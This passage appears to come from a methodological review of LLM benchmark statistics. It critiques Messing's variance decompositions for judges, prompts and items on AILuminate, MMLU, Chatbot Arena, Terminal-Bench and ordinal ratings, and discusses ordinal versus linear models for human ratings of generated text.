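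If the judges instead represent a larger population, the standard error is slightly too small because Messing divides the squared differences between judges by three rather than two. Dividing by two gives an unbiased estimate of the population variance and a standard error of 0.021. With three judges, the estimated standard deviation between judges is also very imprecise. If severities are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 17 percentage points.

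The responses are not fully independent either, since four language models answered each request. The published statistical model has a term for the hazard category but none for the request. If all the variance between responses in a category came from the requests, adding a request term alone would raise the standard error to 0.024.

Another concern is that Messing fits a linear model to yes-or-no verdicts. For the design with one prompt and one judge, a standard error of 0.04 gives an interval that extends past 100%. In a linear model, a difference in severity between judges can also appear as disagreement about particular items. Suppose one judge's log-odds of a "safe" verdict are 1 higher than another's for every response. A response with a 50% chance of passing under the stricter judge has a 73% chance under the other, but for a response with a 99% chance, the difference is only 0.6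 percentage points. The linear model treats these unequal differences as an item-by-judge interaction.

That doesn't seem to explain the interaction here. In another version of the paper, using a logit model raised the interaction's share of the variance from 44% to 87%. Judges therefore disagree about particular responses under either model, but the size of the share depends on the model. Messing recommends the linear model for rates between 30% and 70%, and the safe rate is far outside that range.

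In the same version, Messing tests whether judges disagree because some are less capable than others. Nine judges, in three groups of three, scored 24 items. The item-by-judge interaction made up 60.6% of the variance for the strongest proprietary judges, compared with 23.8% for the original panel and 28.3% for open-weight judges. Messing concludes that differences in capability don't explain the disagreement. The evidence is suggestive, but 24 items are very few for a benchmark on which about 6% of cases are borderline. One or two contested responses could largely determine these shares.

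The results also don't describe AILuminate's official grades. The benchmark uses 12,000 private requests and its own fixed set of safety evaluators, which may agree with one another more or less than Messing's panel did.

### MMLU and the prompt that was left out

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Messing asked three language models 200 questions. Differences between questions in the same subject category accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the mean, while all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

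A linear model is adequate for this conclusion. When Messing refitted the data with a logit model, items contributed 71.4% and prompts 6.1%, which is more than double the prompts' share under the linear model but still small.

The choice of prompts matters much more than the choice of model. Messing left out a fifth prompt, and with it included, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance. In a 200-item analysis in the paper's appendix, prompts and their interaction with the language model contribute 28.5%. The claim that wording barely matters on MMLU is therefore specific to the four wordings Messing used.

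An evaluator can justify leaving out a prompt that breaks Messing's rules, which require all variants to keep the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. But the evaluator should apply such rules before seeing the scores, because removing a prompt for its unusual results would make the estimated prompt variance too small.

Messing also compared ways of spending a fixed budget. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first added questions and then prompts. This agrees with the small gains from repetition that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems.

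Messing also reports that the planned design had about half the error of a strategy that asks every question once under one prompt. At larger budgets this comparison is uneven, because the simpler strategy stops when it runs out of questions, while the planned design continues to collect answers under other prompts. The result shows that additional prompts are a good use of leftover money, but not that the planned design can halve the error with the same number of calls.

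The ordinary intervals performed reasonably well, with coverage of 91% and 93% at the two smallest budgets, compared with at least 97% for the wider intervals. For these questions and the four retained prompts, an average with an ordinary standard error would seldom have been misleading.

### Chatbot Arena with language models as judges

On Chatbot Arena, people judge which of two anonymous responses to their own request is better. Messing had three judge models score 4,676 of these matches under five prompts. For a single score, the judge's severity accounted for 8.8% of the variance, item-by-judge disagreement for 18.0%, and the prompt's main effect for 1.2%.

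Messing then tested intervals that included only the variation between matches. Their coverage fell as the number of matches grew. With 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time. Coverage stayed at 95% for the intervals that included judge and prompt effects.

More data make coverage worse because they shrink the standard error but not the effect of the chosen judge and prompt. If these effects are normally distributed, 78% coverage means that their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the ordinary standard error. This ratio would halve with 500 matches, raising coverage to about 90%, and double with 8,000 matches, lowering coverage to about 53%.

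The target is the average for one fixed panel, so the 78% coverage depends on which judges are on it. The more closely the judges agreed, the better the coverage would have been.

The result also doesn't show that Chatbot Arena's own intervals are too narrow, because the Arena ranks models by people's votes and Messing's analysis replaces those people with language models. Messing cites separate evidence that the human ranking can be fragile: Huang and colleagues (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model.

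A design chosen with Messing's method agreed with people's votes on the matches 7.9 percentage points more often. This is better evidence for using several judges than the coverage result is, because the votes don't depend on the panel.

In Messing's simulations, coverage falls much more steeply, from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. These figures should not be taken as typical, because Messing gave prompts, temperatures and judges similar effects, larger than those in the real ratings on which the simulation was loosely based, to make each source of error visible.

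### Terminal-Bench and overlapping intervals

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether agents can complete tasks in a command-line terminal. Messing's analysis of 22,198 trials gives the same ranking with wider intervals. The published intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring entries, while Messing's separate none.

It would be a mistake to conclude that none of the neighbours differ, because the overlap rule is too strict, as in the *HiBayES* comparisons, and especially so when both agents attempted the same tasks. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1 point. The gap needed to show a difference at the usual 5% level then depends on the method:

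| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals must not overlap | 3.92 points |
| Test of the difference, independent scores | 2.77 points |
| Paired test, correlation of .9 between the scores | 0.88 points |

In the last case, the overlap rule requires a gap more than four times as large as necessary. Wang's comparisons of all pairs of models show that pairing can bring large gains on real benchmarks. Wider intervals make the overlap rule even stricter, although both agents may share some of the added uncertainty, which would then cancel in the comparison.

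Messing makes the same distinction in an appendix, warning that when an evaluator compares two models, the formula for a single score overstates shared sources of error and understates the interactions specific to each model. Those interactions could matter for agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. Messing's framework treats different harnesses as different prompts. If two leaderboard entries use different harnesses, the effect of the harness doesn't cancel, and a paired test would compare the complete agents instead of their language models.

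Small gaps between neighbours are therefore weak evidence about the language models under other conditions. To find out which agents really differ on these tasks, an evaluator would need to analyse the differences task by task.

### Conservatism rated from 1 to 5

Three judges in another of Messing's data sets rated how conservative 150 responses were on an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. In another version of the paper, Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature as a separate evaluation and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the average over all 45. The table includes equivalent figures for earlier safety and MMLU analyses, with the MMLU average calculated separately for each language model.

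| Data | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, wider interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU answers | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 80% | 93% |
| Conservatism ratings | 49% | 93% |

The 49% is a serious failure for anyone who uses a single judge to estimate the panel's average. The 93% (42 of 45 intervals) is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 45 evaluations share the same responses and only three judges. Messing also estimated the wider standard errors from the same data used to test the intervals, so the test can't show how well the intervals would cover a new judge.

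Messing analysed these ratings with a linear model, so the division of variance into severity and disagreement also depends on the assumption that steps between scores are equal. Suppose one judge's average scores for five responses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another's are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The judges rank the responses identically, but a linear analysis attributes a tenth of the variance to item-by-judge interaction. An ordinal model could explain the same scores by giving the second judge more widely spaced thresholds.

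The actual item-by-judge share was 12.8%, so differences in how the judges use the scale could in principle account for much of that share. Fitting separate thresholds for each judge would show whether they do. If so, the remedy would be to recalibrate the judges rather than to examine the responses on which they seem to disagree.

Messing also had the judges compare pairs of responses and choose the more conservative one. The share of variance due to the judge's overall tendency rose from 1.7% to 20.7%. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku chose response A 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The average across the three judges, 34%, is not typical of any of them, and even the wider intervals contained this average only 31% of the time.

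This seems to contradict *Ask Which, Not How Good*, in which pairwise judgments almost eliminated judges' disagreement about systems. Position bias probably explains part of the difference. Messing's judges chose the second response 81% of the time in a pilot and 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order. Pairwise judgments can be more consistent than ratings, but an evaluator has to check each judge for such biases before averaging.

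A smaller study in the same version compares the judges with people. Nine people and three judge models classified 50 responses about state institutions as propaganda or not. A single judge under one configuration matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, and the combined verdict matched it 80.2% of the time. The models matched the majority on every response in the third where their verdicts varied least, but on only 54.6% in the third where they varied most. These figures are rough because each third has only about 17 responses, but they suggest that disagreement between judges can help an evaluator decide which responses people should check.

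### Human ratings of generated text

None of Messing's reanalyses tests whether an ordinal model would lead to a different conclusion from a linear one. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) studies this question for human ratings of computer-generated text. It uses published data sets of about 3,000 to 41,000 ratings each, covering summaries, conversation, restaurant descriptions and other texts. Most of the ratings were on six-point scales.

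Howcroft and Rieser fitted a cumulative probit model with random effects for raters and items to each data set, rather than treating the ratings as measurements, as is usual. They used the estimated thresholds and variances to simulate new experiments comparing two systems, then analysed each one with both an ordinal and a linear mixed model.

The simulations varied the number of items (50, 100 or 500), the number of ratings per text (3 or 10), the spread between raters and items, and the true difference between the systems. Each combination was simulated 100 times to count how often each model found a significant difference. The ordinal model detected more of the true differences in every setting, especially when the spread was large and the difference small. With 50 items, it had about the same power as the linear model with 100.

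Nine of the 12 estimated differences between systems in the published data were below 0.46 on the latent scale, which is three quarters of the average distance between thresholds. Howcroft and Rieser conclude that a typical study, with about 100 items and three ratings per text, would usually need an ordinal model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

But the simulation favours the ordinal model, because the simulated ratings come from an ordinal model of the same kind. Howcroft and Rieser also didn't simulate experiments in which the two systems were equally good, so they report no false-positive rates. Those rates matter because a test that declares too many differences significant will also detect more of the true ones.

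This omission matters because the advantage expected from theory is much smaller. Suppose two systems differ by a small shift on a normal latent scale and every rating is independent. In large samples, the precision of a comparison of means, relative to the ordinal model, is the squared correlation between the category numbers and the average latent value within each category. Howcroft and Rieser's figures imply an average spacing of 0.61 between thresholds. With six categories at that spacing and ratings centred on the scale, the relative precision is over .99. It falls only to about .97 if items differ by about one latent standard deviation. By this calculation, a linear model needs 50 to 52 items to match the precision of an ordinal model with 50.

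The significance tests may account for part of the gap. The linear models used a small-sample correction, while the ordinal package normally uses a large-sample approximation. With 50 items per system, three ratings per text and 25 ratings per person, each simulated experiment had only about 12 raters. With so few raters, an uncorrected 5% test can produce false positives 7% or 8% of the time. That still seems too small an increase to explain a doubling, so the simulation should be rerun with no true difference between systems before evaluators use the result to plan studies.

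Howcroft and Rieser's reanalysis gives no evidence that ordinal models change rankings. The simulations assume a single shift and equal spread, so they can't produce the reversed orderings that arise when one group's ratings are more spread out. The paper's most secure practical finding, which comes from the data themselves, is that raters who received training and clearer instructions agreed more closely. Closer agreement makes real differences easier to detect under either model.

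### Comparisons of several methods on the same scores

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to analyse the same language-model scores with averages, ordinal models and item response models and compare the conclusions. Item response studies of judges, such as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* and the severity estimates by Sachdeva and Boudol, mainly examine how the judges behave. Some studies compare two of the three approaches.

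*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) uses ordinal mixed models to check score-based results. Experts and four language models rated simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions, in which an AI system played the counsellor, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-points. The counsellor was GPT with a minimal prompt, GPT with a prompt design called SMDP, or Claude with SMDP.

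The ordinal models supported the direction of the original findings. Experts rated GPT with the minimal prompt below both SMDP versions on all five outcomes, and their ratings of the two SMDP versions did not differ significantly. The ordinal analysis also confirmed that experts and language models responded differently to the three counsellors, with the weakest evidence for empathy (p = .012). This is a fairly easy test of whether the methods agree, because the minimal prompt was clearly worse. It doesn't show whether they would agree when comparing several counsellors of similar quality.

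Two studies described earlier suggest the same conclusion. Keller and colleagues compared averages with mixed models, and Ahn compared averages with a graded response model. Ahn's small improvements imply that the order of some individual texts changed, but they don't show how often a ranking of models would change.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* claims, citing earlier research, that treating ordinal scores as interval data produces "systematic inversions in estimated effects". None of the reanalyses of language-model scores in this section reports an inversion, but they are a weak test of the claim because most either use right-or-wrong scores or don't fit an ordinal model with separate spreads.

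Changing the judge or the prompt has affected conclusions more clearly than changing the statistical model. Messing summarises a study by Baumann and colleagues (2025), who used language models to label data for 37 annotation tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong when the choice of language model and prompt varied in ordinary ways. A researcher who deliberately chose the configuration could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.
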